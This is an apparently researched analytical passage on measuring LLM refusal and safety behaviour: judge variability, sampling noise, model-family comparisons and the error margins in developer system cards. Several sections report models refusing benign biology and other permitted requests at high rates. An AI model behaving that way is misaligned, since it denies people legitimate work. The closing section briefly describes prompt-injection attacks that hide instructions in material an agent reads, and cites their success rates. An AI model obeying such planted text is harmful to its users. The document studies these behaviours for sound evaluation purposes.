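The rankings from different judge prompts differed mostly in the middle. Zhang repeatedly drew new sets of requests from the 400 to test how stable the order was. In 83.6% of these sets, the order of GLM-5 and Claude differed between at least two of the twelve judge prompts. This is a strict test, because one differing prompt is enough to fail it. On the original 400 requests, GLM-5 had the higher harmful rate under nine prompts and Claude under two, with one tie. DeepSeek almost always ranked as the least safe model.

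Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which prompt is most accurate. It also used one response per request, and new responses might change the rankings. It measured harmful responses rather than refusals, and refusal labels may be less sensitive to the judge's prompt. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), a judge model agreed closely with two human reviewers on whether a response helped, deflected or refused. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.89 with one reviewer and 0.93 with the other. For judgements about harm, kappa was only 0.56 and 0.50.

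Zhang also tried other judge models. GLM-5's average harmful rate was 14.2%, against 7.9% for Claude, but GLM-5 received only the third wording of each combination. Claude's average under those wordings was 17.0%, so the difference may come from the prompts rather than from GLM-5 being stricter. To separate the two effects, every judge has to grade the same responses under every prompt.

### How much of the error comes from the judge

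Messing ran such an experiment on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Three judge models repeatedly graded 141 responses from four models under several prompts. About 94% of the labels were "safe". The table shows how much each source contributed to the variance of the average score.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter overall | 43.8% |
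| Responses differ within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Prompt wording affects judges differently | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

The three sources that involve judges add up to 73%. When Messing left out one judge at a time, the total ranged from 68% to 83%. Random differences between repeated gradings contributed less than 0.5%.

So did the effect of prompt wording averaged over all the judges. This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang, because a wording that makes one judge stricter may make another more lenient, and the table counts that effect separately. Zhang's main experiment used only Claude as a judge, so it couldn't distinguish a wording that affects all judges from one that affects only Claude.

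The usual standard error is too small because it is calculated from the differences between responses. If a strict judge raises every response's chance of an "unsafe" label, those differences barely change, and adding prompts doesn't reduce the judge's effect. In the safety data and a second study, on ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected intervals were about two to three times as wide.

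More data can make the interval more misleading. Messing tested this on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare responses from two models. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average across all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. Intervals from 100 comparisons contained it more often because they were wider.

For AILuminate, Messing estimates that three judges with three prompts each would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one prompt, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and grading everything eight times would cost 120 times as much as the single-judge design and reduce the error by only a further 5%. Three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges vary in general, and the shares would change with the number of responses. MLCommons, which publishes the benchmark, also funded Messing's salary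 for the work.

### Identical responses, different labels

Random judge errors have little effect on an average over many responses, but they matter when a decision depends on individual items. The Japan AI Safety Institute released an open-source tool for safety evaluations in September 2025. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that the tool called its judge model without setting a temperature, so the judge ran at the provider's default of 1. Over 20 runs, responses near the pass/fail boundary passed on some and failed on others, and the least stable ones split almost evenly.

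Setting the temperature to zero made labels more stable, but one or two of the seven borderline items Tamba tested still changed label. Tamba studied only items near the boundary, so the results don't show how often labels change on ordinary items. Evaluators can no longer set the temperature on some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also found that safety judges changed their votes at temperature zero. It suggests that these judges rated the two responses they were comparing as almost equally safe, and it recommends averaging several gradings. Averaging worked well in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), where a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of the scores for one response rose from 0.07 at temperature zero to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the five-score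 averages matched the intended order of the responses equally well at all three temperatures.

### Separating judge flips from model flips

An evaluator who has stored the responses can measure how many flips come from the judge. The first step is to grade the same responses again with the same judge and instructions. The text is identical, so any label that changes is a judge flip. The evaluator then collects a new response to each prompt and grades it once. Changes between the old and new responses include both kinds of flip, so

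flips from the model = flips on new responses − flips on re-grading

If 3% of labels change on re-grading and 8% change on new responses, the model accounts for 5 percentage points.

The subtraction is correct on average if the gradings are independent. Let q be the probability that the judge labels a particular response a refusal, and let m be the average of q over all the responses the model might give to the prompt. Two gradings of the same response disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), while gradings of two new responses disagree with probability 2m(1 − m). The second probability minus the average of the first is twice the variance of q, which is zero if q is the same for every response.

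Some of the remaining flips may be judge errors. If a judge always misclassifies one phrasing of a refusal as an answer, a model that refuses in every run will appear to flip when it uses that phrasing in only some of them. Re-grading can't reveal this, because the judge repeats the mistake. Kadadekar found such errors only by reading the responses.

Re-grading also provides a baseline for testing whether the wording of the judge's instructions affects its grades. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five judge models grade the quality of texts at a temperature close to zero. When they repeated the same prompt five times, agreement was 0.89 by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels). With five wordings that people considered equivalent, it averaged 0.40 across eight grading tasks. But repeating the same prompt at a temperature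 of 0.7 gave 0.39, so without a baseline an evaluator could easily mistake ordinary sampling noise for an effect of wording.

### What panels and human labels add

Sampling more responses brings the measured rate closer to the value given by the formula above, which includes the judge's errors. With GuardReasoner's error rates, a model that never refuses would have a measured refusal rate of 5.8% even after a million responses.

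Using several judges can offset their individual biases. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 questions of a conversation test, then score their own and one another's responses. The scores from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B tied it for first place, but the average across all five judges put it last. When one randomly chosen judge scored five responses to every question, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's in 51% of trials. Rotating the five judges, so that each scored one of the five responses, reduced this to 20% with the same number of scores.

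A panel can't correct a bias that all its members share. Zhu and colleagues used the panel's average as the reference, so their figures measure how well a cheaper design reproduces that average, not how accurate the panel is. Jordan's two judges agreed with each other on all eight responses they got wrong.

A judge model's refusal to grade may also depend on how its instructions are worded. *JudgeSense* found that rewording them could change whether the judge gave a verdict. It excludes cases without a verdict from its consistency score, because otherwise a judge that refused every item would look perfectly consistent.

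Human labels on a random subset let the evaluator estimate the judge's errors and correct the rate:

corrected rate = (measured rate − share of answers wrongly flagged) / (share of refusals caught − share of answers wrongly flagged)

Correcting a measured rate of 7.6% with GuardReasoner's error rates recovers the true 2%, but the accuracy of the correction depends on how well those error rates are estimated. If people check 100 answers and find that the judge wrongly flagged six, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 2% to 13%. The corrected refusal rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 6%.

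When refusals are rare, it is often better to have people read every flagged response, as *Refusal Is Not Scored* did. This removes false alarms, and reading a random sample of unflagged responses shows roughly how many refusals the judge missed. Each model needs its own sample, because a judge that detects one model's usual way of refusing may miss another's.

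## Comparing model families

Users and developers often describe whole model families as cautious or permissive. An evaluation supports such a claim only if the difference between families persists when the evaluator repeats or rewords the test, and if the tested models are typical of their families. Larsen found that Gemma flipped less often than three other models, but tested only one model per family, so the result may hold only for those four models.

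### Nineteen models on the same biology prompts

The 141 prompts in *RefusalBench* ask for help with protein research and form 47 matched triples. The prompts in each triple share a task, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target, and differ only in the target. The benign version names a human protein, the borderline version names one from a dangerous organism, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version names a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen. In May 2026 the researchers sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models at a temperature of 0.7. Three judge models labeled each response as full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal or no usable response, and the researchers used the majority label.

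Refusal rates, counting both direct and indirect refusals, ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The researchers also report a range of 0.6% to 94.9%, which probably includes unusable responses, and their methods section defines the main measure as direct refusals plus unusable responses. Including unusable responses raises the average across all models only from 30.2% to 31.5%, but the definition can matter a lot for an individual model. GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate on dual-use requests was 42.1% counting direct and indirect refusals, and 31.0% counting direct refusals and unusable responses.

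The gaps between models are too large for random flips to explain. Kimi refused 91.5% of the benign requests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Three other Claude models each refused about a third, and the remaining 13 models each refused at most 6%.

Which models refuse most depends on the tasks. Over all prompts, Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused about 75% of requests and GPT-5.5 refused 66%. On prompts about writing analysis scripts, GPT-5.5 refused 97% and these Claude models refused only 47% to 48%. A benchmark of mostly scripting tasks would therefore reverse the comparison, even if the evaluator ran it many times. DeepSeek R1 refused few requests, but Claude models tended to answer the ones it did refuse.

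### Four other system prompts

In the main test, the researchers used one short system prompt to tell the model to be a helpful computational biology assistant and answer as completely as possible. To measure the system prompt's effect, they tried four alternatives on five models, using 36 of the test prompts and sampling each five times. The table shows the share of requests refused.

| System prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Amazon Nova Pro | DeepSeek R1 | Mistral Large 3 |
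|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| The model is a senior researcher who weighs the risk of misuse | 83.3% | 97.2% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| The user is a credentialed researcher | 87.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Refuse when in doubt | 80.6% | 100.0% | 86.7% | 31.1% | 35.6% |

The two Claude models' refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 points, and the other models' by 27 to 87 points. The ranking of providers held under all four system prompts only at the extremes, although the researchers conclude that it held throughout. Opus 4.7 always refused most. Nova Pro went from no refusals to more than Sonnet 4.6 when told to refuse if in doubt.

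Claude's stability is also partly a ceiling effect. Both Claude models refused every borderline and dual-use request under every system prompt, so their refusal rate on two thirds of the test could not rise. On the benign third, Sonnet refused 41.7% of requests with no system prompt and 61.7% when the system prompt described the user as a credentialed researcher. Averaging over the three risk levels shrinks this 20-point change to 6.7 points. The change is uncertain because it is based on 12 prompts. The published confidence intervals overlap (30% to 54% and 49% to 73%), although the researchers describe them as separate.

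Even so, Kucherenko and colleagues also found that stating a respectable purpose can increase refusals, in their case by adding a sentence about a user's legal role.

The definition of refusal mattered much more here than in the main test. One of the three replacement judges labelled 58% of its assigned responses unusable, including long technical answers. Counting those labels as refusals would have raised DeepSeek R1's refusal rate without a system prompt from 15.0% to 93.3%.

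### Claude's weights or Anthropic's access path

After adjusting for task type and risk level, the researchers estimate that the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by other responses) were 21 times as high for Claude models as for the others. They attribute this to Anthropic's access path and don't claim that Claude's weights alone produce it.

One of their reasons is that 2,218 of the 2,223 Claude refusals (99.8%) carry the same reason code, "safety policy", which they take as a sign of a few standard refusals applied to many prompts. But their procedure automatically gave that code to every response with a marker for filtered content, so the coding rule may largely explain the uniformity.

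The marker itself is better evidence, because it accompanied every Claude refusal on a separate set of 15 openly harmful prompts and the great majority of those in the system-prompt test. It's less clear whose filter was at work, because different parts of the paper attribute the marker to Anthropic's own service, to Amazon's Bedrock and to OpenRouter. The last two sell access to models from many developers.

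Sonnet refused 41.7% of the benign requests both with and without the strictest system prompt, which told it to refuse when in doubt. That instruction should make a cautious model refuse more. The unchanged rate also points to a filter, because the rate would stay the same if one blocked the same five of the 12 prompts every time and Sonnet answered the other seven. The experiment can't show what Sonnet would have done with the blocked prompts.

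The source of the refusals matters for any claim about Claude's training. If four Claude models share one external filter, their similar results partly reflect that filter.

### Youden's J

*Youden's J*, a measure from medical testing, combines the refusal rates on dangerous and benign requests into one score for how well a model tells them apart:

J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of benign requests refused

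The score is 1 for a model that refuses every dangerous request and no benign one, and 0 for a model that refuses both kinds equally often, such as one that refuses everything or nothing.

*RefusalBench* calculates J in two ways. The first counts the dual-use prompts as the dangerous ones, and the second uses the 15 openly harmful prompts.

| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J, dual-use | J, openly harmful |
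|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 32.3% | 100.0% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
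| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Kimi refused the most requests but hardly distinguished between them, and its J was close to zero. Llama refused the fewest and also had a J close to zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest J but only the seventh-highest refusal rate.

A model's score depends heavily on what counts as dangerous. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, refused 96% of the openly harmful requests but helped at least partly with most of the dual-use ones. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research on dangerous organisms, so it's debatable whether a model should refuse them. Someone who thinks models should answer them would not count Gemini's low first score against it. The researchers acknowledge that expert reviewers would have to decide which borderline refusals were justified.

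J also weights both kinds of mistake equally, but a laboratory that works only with human proteins will care about the benign column regardless of J.

### A gap that vanishes and a gap that stays

Suppose two models behave identically. As in the earlier example, each always refuses 20 of 200 benign prompts, never refuses 120, and refuses each of the other 60 one time in three. An evaluator runs the set once on each model. By chance, model A refuses 46 prompts and model B refuses 34, a gap of 6 percentage points.

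The paired analysis uses only the prompts on which the models differ. Both models refused 26 prompts, A alone refused 20 and B alone refused 8. A sign test on the 28 differing prompts gives a p-value of 0.04, so the evaluator might report that A is more cautious. Chance produces a gap this large between two identical models less than 3% of the time. But if the evaluator compares six identical models, the widest gap between any two will be this large about 20% of the time.

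The evaluator now sends every prompt five more times to both models. Model A refuses an average of 40.8 of the 200 prompts per run, and model B refuses 39.4. The gap has fallen to 0.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.0 for these prompts. The first run should be excluded because its surprising result prompted the follow-up. Including it would give a gap of 1.6 points.

*RefusalBench* found a real difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Their overall refusal rates were 75.0% and 90.9%, so in a typical single run Opus 4.7 would refuse about 22 more of the 141 prompts. Among the 703 pairs of responses matched by prompt and run, only Opus 4.7 refused in 112, and only Opus 4.6 refused in one.

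Going by the majority of five samples per prompt, the newer version refused 23 prompts that the older one had answered, and answered none that the older one had refused. Of the 23 prompts, 21 were benign. A sign test on these 23 prompts gives a p-value below one in a million. The researchers tested the 703 pairs as if they were independent, although they came from only 141 prompts. This overstates the strength of the evidence but doesn't change the conclusion.

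Opus 4.5 and 4.6 got different labels in only six of the 703 pairs, three in each direction. They would have differed far more often if either version had frequently flipped between refusing and answering. The figures imply an average flip rate below 1%, so a single run of each version would have led to the same conclusion about these prompts.

### Three samples or a hundred

Other models may be less consistent. Broadwater argues in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that taking only a few samples per prompt can hide large differences between models. The method, *Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, is based on the engineering practice of stressing a component until its faults appear. An evaluator sends the same prompts many times, sometimes at higher temperatures, and estimates how often a response fails.

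Broadwater tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. A shallow test took three samples of each prompt at temperature 0 and scored each response 1 if it was safe, 0.5 if it didn't clearly refuse a harmful request, and 0 if it was harmful or incoherent. GPT-OSS averaged 0.989 and Gemma 0.978. A deep test took 100 samples at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. At temperature 0, 7.8% of GPT-OSS's responses and 19.5% of Gemma's failed.

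Temperature can't have caused the separation, because both comparisons used temperature 0. Greater depth doesn't explain it either, because more samples make an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Based on the deep test's label rates, the shallow averages should have been about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma. With three samples of each prompt, chance would rarely move the average by more than 0.03, but the shallow scores were higher by 0.06 and 0.10. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps how the scores were calculated, but Broadwater doesn't say what.

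In another of the study's comparisons, every model had a lower share of prompts without any failure in the deep test. This share is bound to fall with more samples per prompt, just as a flip rate is bound to rise, so this comparison also doesn't show that deeper testing reveals worse behaviour.

The deep test still gives useful estimates for these prompts, although the size of the gap depends on what counts as a failure.

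| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also responses without a clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also incoherent responses | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of Gemma's failures are responses without a clear refusal. Under the judge's instructions, even a safe, ethical answer to a harmful request counts as one of these unless it explicitly refuses, so some of these responses may have been harmless. Most of GPT-OSS's failures are incoherent text, which may have become rarer at higher temperatures, since the model's total failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. The other three models' failure rates changed little with temperature.

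The choice of prompts remains a source of error even with 100 samples per prompt. Gemma failed only 5.5% of the time at temperature 0 on a different set of prompts, which Broadwater used to calibrate the method.

### New prompts and other benchmarks

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested how much model rankings depend on the benchmark. They took five benchmarks of harmful requests and paired each one's prompts with every benchmark's scoring method. The 13 open models included standard versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen, three abliterated models and six fine-tuned ones. Each model answered each prompt once, at a temperature of 0.6, and all five methods scored that same response. One method labelled nearly every response unsafe, so the researchers left it out of the rankings.

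Models at the extremes of the ranking moved little. Gemma 2 9B was always among the three safest, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. Models in the middle moved much more. One model fine-tuned for finance spanned nine rank positions, and two other fine-tuned models, one for medicine and one for finance, spanned six each.

Changing the scoring method typically shifted a model's rate of unsafe responses more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 15.5 points against 9.9). The evidence for this difference is weak, since it held for only eight of the 13 models. Some of the variation between sets of prompts could also be random, because each prompt had only one response. The scoring methods were compared on the same prompts, so variation between them could be random only if the judges were inconsistent.

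Agreement also depended on the type of harm. Model rankings from different benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy, so a model that ranks as safe on one benchmark's privacy prompts may rank quite differently on another's.

An evaluator can also use new prompts for every test. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generates them from sources such as Wikipedia and a database of AI incidents. Three independent runs, each with its own prompts, produced similar rankings. The average Kendall's tau between runs was about 0.93 for safety and 0.85 for over-refusal, so these rankings don't depend on one set of prompts.

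The new safety ranking was almost uncorrelated with the ranking from a fixed benchmark (tau = −0.02). Deniz and colleagues attributed this mainly to the fixed benchmark's scoring, which averaged seven tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with two tests of whether their text contains harmful language. With only the seven refusal tests, tau rose to 0.67.

The 14 models safely handled between 52% and 99% of the new harmful prompts. The range would probably be narrower on an ordinary set of harmful prompts, because the system prioritizes prompts on which models disagree.

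### From a few models to a family

A reliable gap between two models still doesn't show that their families differ. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) argue that refusal behaviour varies less within families than between them, so one model is a reasonable guide to others in its family. They used greedy decoding to collect over 7.1 million responses from 21 open models. On prompts about demographic groups, the over-refusal rate rose only from 6.6% in Llama 2 7B to 8.6% in Llama 3.1 8B, while it stayed low across several generations of Qwen models.

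The test of the difference between the Llama and Qwen families gives a p-value of 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance. It compares only six models. Collecting millions of responses makes the estimate for each model precise but doesn't add models to either family.

Models from one developer can also differ greatly. The table compares pairs on the same prompts within each row.

| Developer | Measure | Lower | Higher | Gap |
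|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Benign biology requests refused | GPT-5.4 Mini, 4.3% | GPT-5.5, 57.9% | 53.6 points |
| Anthropic | Benign biology requests refused | Claude Opus 4.6, 33.3% | Claude Opus 4.7, 76.6% | 43.3 |
| Anthropic | Benign general requests answered | Claude 3.5, 67.8% | Claude 4.5, 96.8% | 29.0 |
| OpenAI | Harmful requests handled safely | GPT-4o, 68.0% | GPT-5, 96.9% | 28.9 |
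| Google | Harmful requests handled safely | Gemma 3 27B, 85.5% | Gemma 3 1B, 93.8% | 8.3 |

The biology figures come from *RefusalBench* and the others from Deniz and colleagues. These pairs show that one model's results can be a very poor guide to the rest of its family. They stand out because the gaps are large, so they don't show how much models from one developer typically differ.

Two models per developer are also too few to compare model families. In *RefusalBench*, the two OpenAI models refused an average of 31.1% of the benign requests and the two Gemini models 1.9%. Each average covers 470 responses. If an evaluator treats each model as one observation of its family, the 29-point gap has a standard error of 27 points. The standard error is this large because the two OpenAI models refused at very different rates, so an evaluator can't tell from them how often a third would refuse.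 Treating all the responses as independent would make the gap 13 times its standard error, and the difference between the families would wrongly look certain.

Even four models give only a rough estimate of a family's average refusal rate on benign requests. The four Claude models refused between 32.3% and 76.6% of these requests, with an average of 43.8%. If they were independent draws from a family whose refusal rates are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the family's average would run from about 9% to 79%.

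The same issue affects the estimate that Claude models had 21 times the odds of refusing. The 95% interval ran from 15 to 30 when the analysis allowed for different prompts, and from 6 to 78 when it allowed for different models. The second interval is the relevant one for a claim about Anthropic's models in general. It is probably still too narrow, because the method used to calculate it needs many more models than the four from Anthropic and 14 from other developers in this analysis.

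*Mixed-effects models* build this reasoning into the analysis. A simple one for refusals is

log-odds of refusal = overall level + family effect + model effect + prompt effect

where the log-odds is the logarithm of the odds of a refusal. The evaluator treats the families, the models within each family and the prompts as samples from wider populations, and estimates how much each kind of effect varies. If the family effects vary much more than the model effects, knowing a new model's family helps to predict how often it will refuse. If the model effects vary more, the family name is of little use.

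The model effect is essential because, without it, the analysis would compare the difference between families only with the variation between prompts and responses, and enough responses would make almost any difference significant. Statisticians call this mistake *pseudo-replication*. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) avoids it in a study of coding agents by letting the effect of a change vary from task to task, so that repeated runs of one task don't count as new tasks. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* warns that methods that ignore how results are grouped can produce spurious differences between models.

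*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK AI Security Institute's software for this kind of analysis. NIST found that mixed-effects models give similar accuracy estimates to simpler methods and estimate the uncertainty more efficiently, provided that their assumptions hold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted a mixed-effects model to 29,923 results from 54 AI models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. This statistical model has separate terms for AI models that do unusually well on one benchmark and for those that suit a particular scaffold. An evaluator with enough AI models per developer could add a term for model family in the same way.

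Few evaluations include enough models from each family to separate the effect of the family from the effect of the individual model. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how 16 models from six families word their refusals of harmful requests. The models were chosen partly to compare sizes and generations within a family, but only one came from Google and one from xAI, so the two effects can't be separated for those families.

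A mixed-effects model also assumes that the tested AI models resemble a random sample of their family, which they rarely do. Evaluators tend to pick flagship models, and successive versions often share training data and filters. A developer can also change its policy between versions, which may explain the jump from Opus 4.6 to 4.7. Even a complete record of past models may therefore not predict the next one. An evaluator who only needs to choose between two available models can avoid this problem by comparing them directly and making no claim about their families.

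## What developers report and what deployment data add

Someone choosing between two models often starts with the developer's own tests. Developers publish the results in *system cards*, documents that accompany a new model and compare it with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives error margins for many of its refusal tests. The two models have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards.

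For the main tests, Anthropic used harmful and benign requests in seven languages. It tested each model through the API without a system prompt, and also tested most of them with the system prompt from claude.ai, its consumer site. It left out the extra filters it uses in production.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Benign requests refused, API | Benign requests refused, claude.ai |
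|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (±0.73) | 0% | 0.34% (±0.06) |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (±0.16) | 0.09% (±0.02) | 0.47% (±0.08) |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (±0.15) | 0.59% (±0.05) | 1.54% (±0.10) |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (±0.21) | 0.01% (±0.01) | 0.59% (±0.08) |

The system prompt raised every model's refusal rate on benign requests and reversed the order of Fable 5 and Opus 5.

### What the error margins cover

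Anthropic doesn't define the margins beside these results or give the number of prompts, but a smaller test in the same card, with 300 harmful and 300 benign requests about elections, may show how it calculates the margins. On claude.ai, Opus 5 refused 0.33% (±0.66%) of the benign requests. One refusal in 300 independent responses would give the same rate, with a 95% margin of 0.65%. On the API, where Anthropic combines results with and without step-by-step thinking, the rate was 0.17% (±0.33%), which fits one refusal in 600. The election test therefore appears to be a single run in each setting, with 95% margins that treat the responses as independent.

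Margins like these include both data noise and prediction noise, so they apply to performance on similar prompts in general, which NIST calls generalized accuracy. They don't account for judge errors or correlations between related prompts. For example, if the seven languages contain translations of the same requests, and the labels within each set of translations have a correlation of 0.3, the margins in the table should be about 1.7 times as wide.

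By the same calculation, the margins on harmful requests imply about 26,000 responses for Fable 5 but only about 3,600 for Fable 5.1. Either Anthropic collected far fewer responses from the new model or it calculated its margin differently.

When a model refuses no requests, Anthropic reports 0% without a margin of error. For zero refusals in the 300 benign election requests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the true refusal rate, so a score of 0% doesn't show that a model refuses less often than one that scored 0.33%.

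Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 differ by 1.7 points on harmful requests, more than twice the combined margin of 0.75, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Most of the gap comes from illegal substances, one of the 16 policy areas, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details meant to reduce harm. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted many of these responses as harmful even when they discouraged drug use. A different mix of topics or a more lenient judge could shrink the gap considerably.

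Some older comparisons were far too small to reliably detect the differences they reported. In 2025, Anthropic reported benign refusal rates of 0.08% (±0.09%) for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.05% (±0.07%) for Opus 4. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% probability would take about 113,000 independent responses from each model.

Readers also can't safely compare figures from different cards, because Anthropic updates its tests and the results for older models change. In the 2026 card, Anthropic corrects an error by Gray Swan, a security company that tests its models. A default setting had changed, so some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking.

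### Sixty-one prompts, ten times each

One test in the Fable 5.1 card does repeat its prompts. Anthropic gave models 61 malicious requests, ten times each, in Claude Code, its programming agent. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% and Opus 5 refused 83.6%. The card gives no error margins for this test.

Each model gave 610 responses, so the percentages correspond to 551 and 510 refusals. If all the responses were independent, the 6.7-point gap would have a standard error of 1.9 points and would be highly significant. For these particular 61 requests, the standard error is at most 1.9 points because only prediction noise matters, so the gap on this set is real.

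For malicious requests in general, the evidence is much weaker. If a model always treats a given request the same way, ten repeats add no information, and the 610 responses count as 61. An unpaired comparison then has a standard error of 6.1 points and a 95% interval from about −5 to 19. A paired comparison could be more precise, but its result depends on how the 41 extra refusals are spread over the requests. They could come from as few as five requests, and a sign test on five differences in the same direction gives a p-value of 0.06. If Mythos 5.1 instead refused slightly more often on 20 requests and less often on none, the evidence would be very strong.

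Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of refusals for each request. Methods that separate variation between prompts from variation between repeats, such as the UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES software, also need these counts. If each model responded consistently to a given request, an unpaired comparison would need about 390 different requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6.7-point gap.

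The companion test of 61 permitted requests has the same problem. Mythos 5.1 helped in 98.4% of the runs and Opus 5 in 99.7%. Mythos 5.1 would get that score if it failed to help with one request all ten times and helped in every other run.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, does account for uncertainty in one comparison in its executive summary, where it describes the model's election results as slightly lower than those of Opus 5 but within the margin of error. In the Claude Code and computer-use tests, Opus 5.5 helped with permitted security tasks more often than the other models and refused malicious requests least often. An evaluation that reported only one of these rates would make Opus 5.5 look like either the best or the worst model.

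### The case for small tests

Academic safety tests are often smaller than these. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that common sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some researchers use as few as 40 of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%. Few papers report such intervals, and most use greedy decoding, which differs from how people use chatbots.

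Technical details can matter as much as sample size. When Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B under several reasonable configurations, the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. The configurations differed in, for example, the model's numerical precision and the template that marks the turns of a conversation.

The same paper also defends small prompt sets and automated judges. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of computations per prompt, so larger sets would exclude many university groups. Small sets let researchers test ideas quickly, and 50 prompts were enough to show that one new attack succeeded very often. Earlier work also found that 100 well-chosen questions can approximate a model's score on the full MMLU exam. Automated judges make mistakes, but no other method is practical at scale. Noisy measurements evidently don't stop progress, since image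 generation advanced quickly despite flawed metrics.

This defence works well for large effects, but today's over-refusal rates are tiny. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.34% on claude.ai, a run over 150 prompts would show no refusals 60% of the time. The argument from limited resources is also weaker here. As Beyer and colleagues point out, testing for over-refusal takes only one response per prompt and no search for an attack, so even groups with little computing power can test large samples. The main remaining work is writing and checking the prompts.

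### When another model answers

Tests without production filters show how a model behaves, but users also encounter the filters. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. When they trigger, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

The 5% can't be compared directly with Fable 5's refusal rates on benign requests. It includes requests that the filter correctly caught, and it counts sessions rather than individual requests. If a session contains 20 requests and each has the same independent chance of triggering the filter, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.26% of requests.

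Evaluators have to decide how to count an answer from the substitute model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how outside testers scored Fable 5. Artificial Analysis included the substitute's answers in its scores. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. In another test, Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 in the middle of tasks, and only a separate log entry recorded the change, so an evaluator who read only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

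The Fable 5.1 card reports an extreme case from Gray Swan's tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. In one set of coding scenarios, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those requests and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% success rate published for Fable 5.1 therefore reflects only attacks that succeeded against the older model. The filter chose which requests each model received, so these results don't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the ones Opus 4.8 answered.

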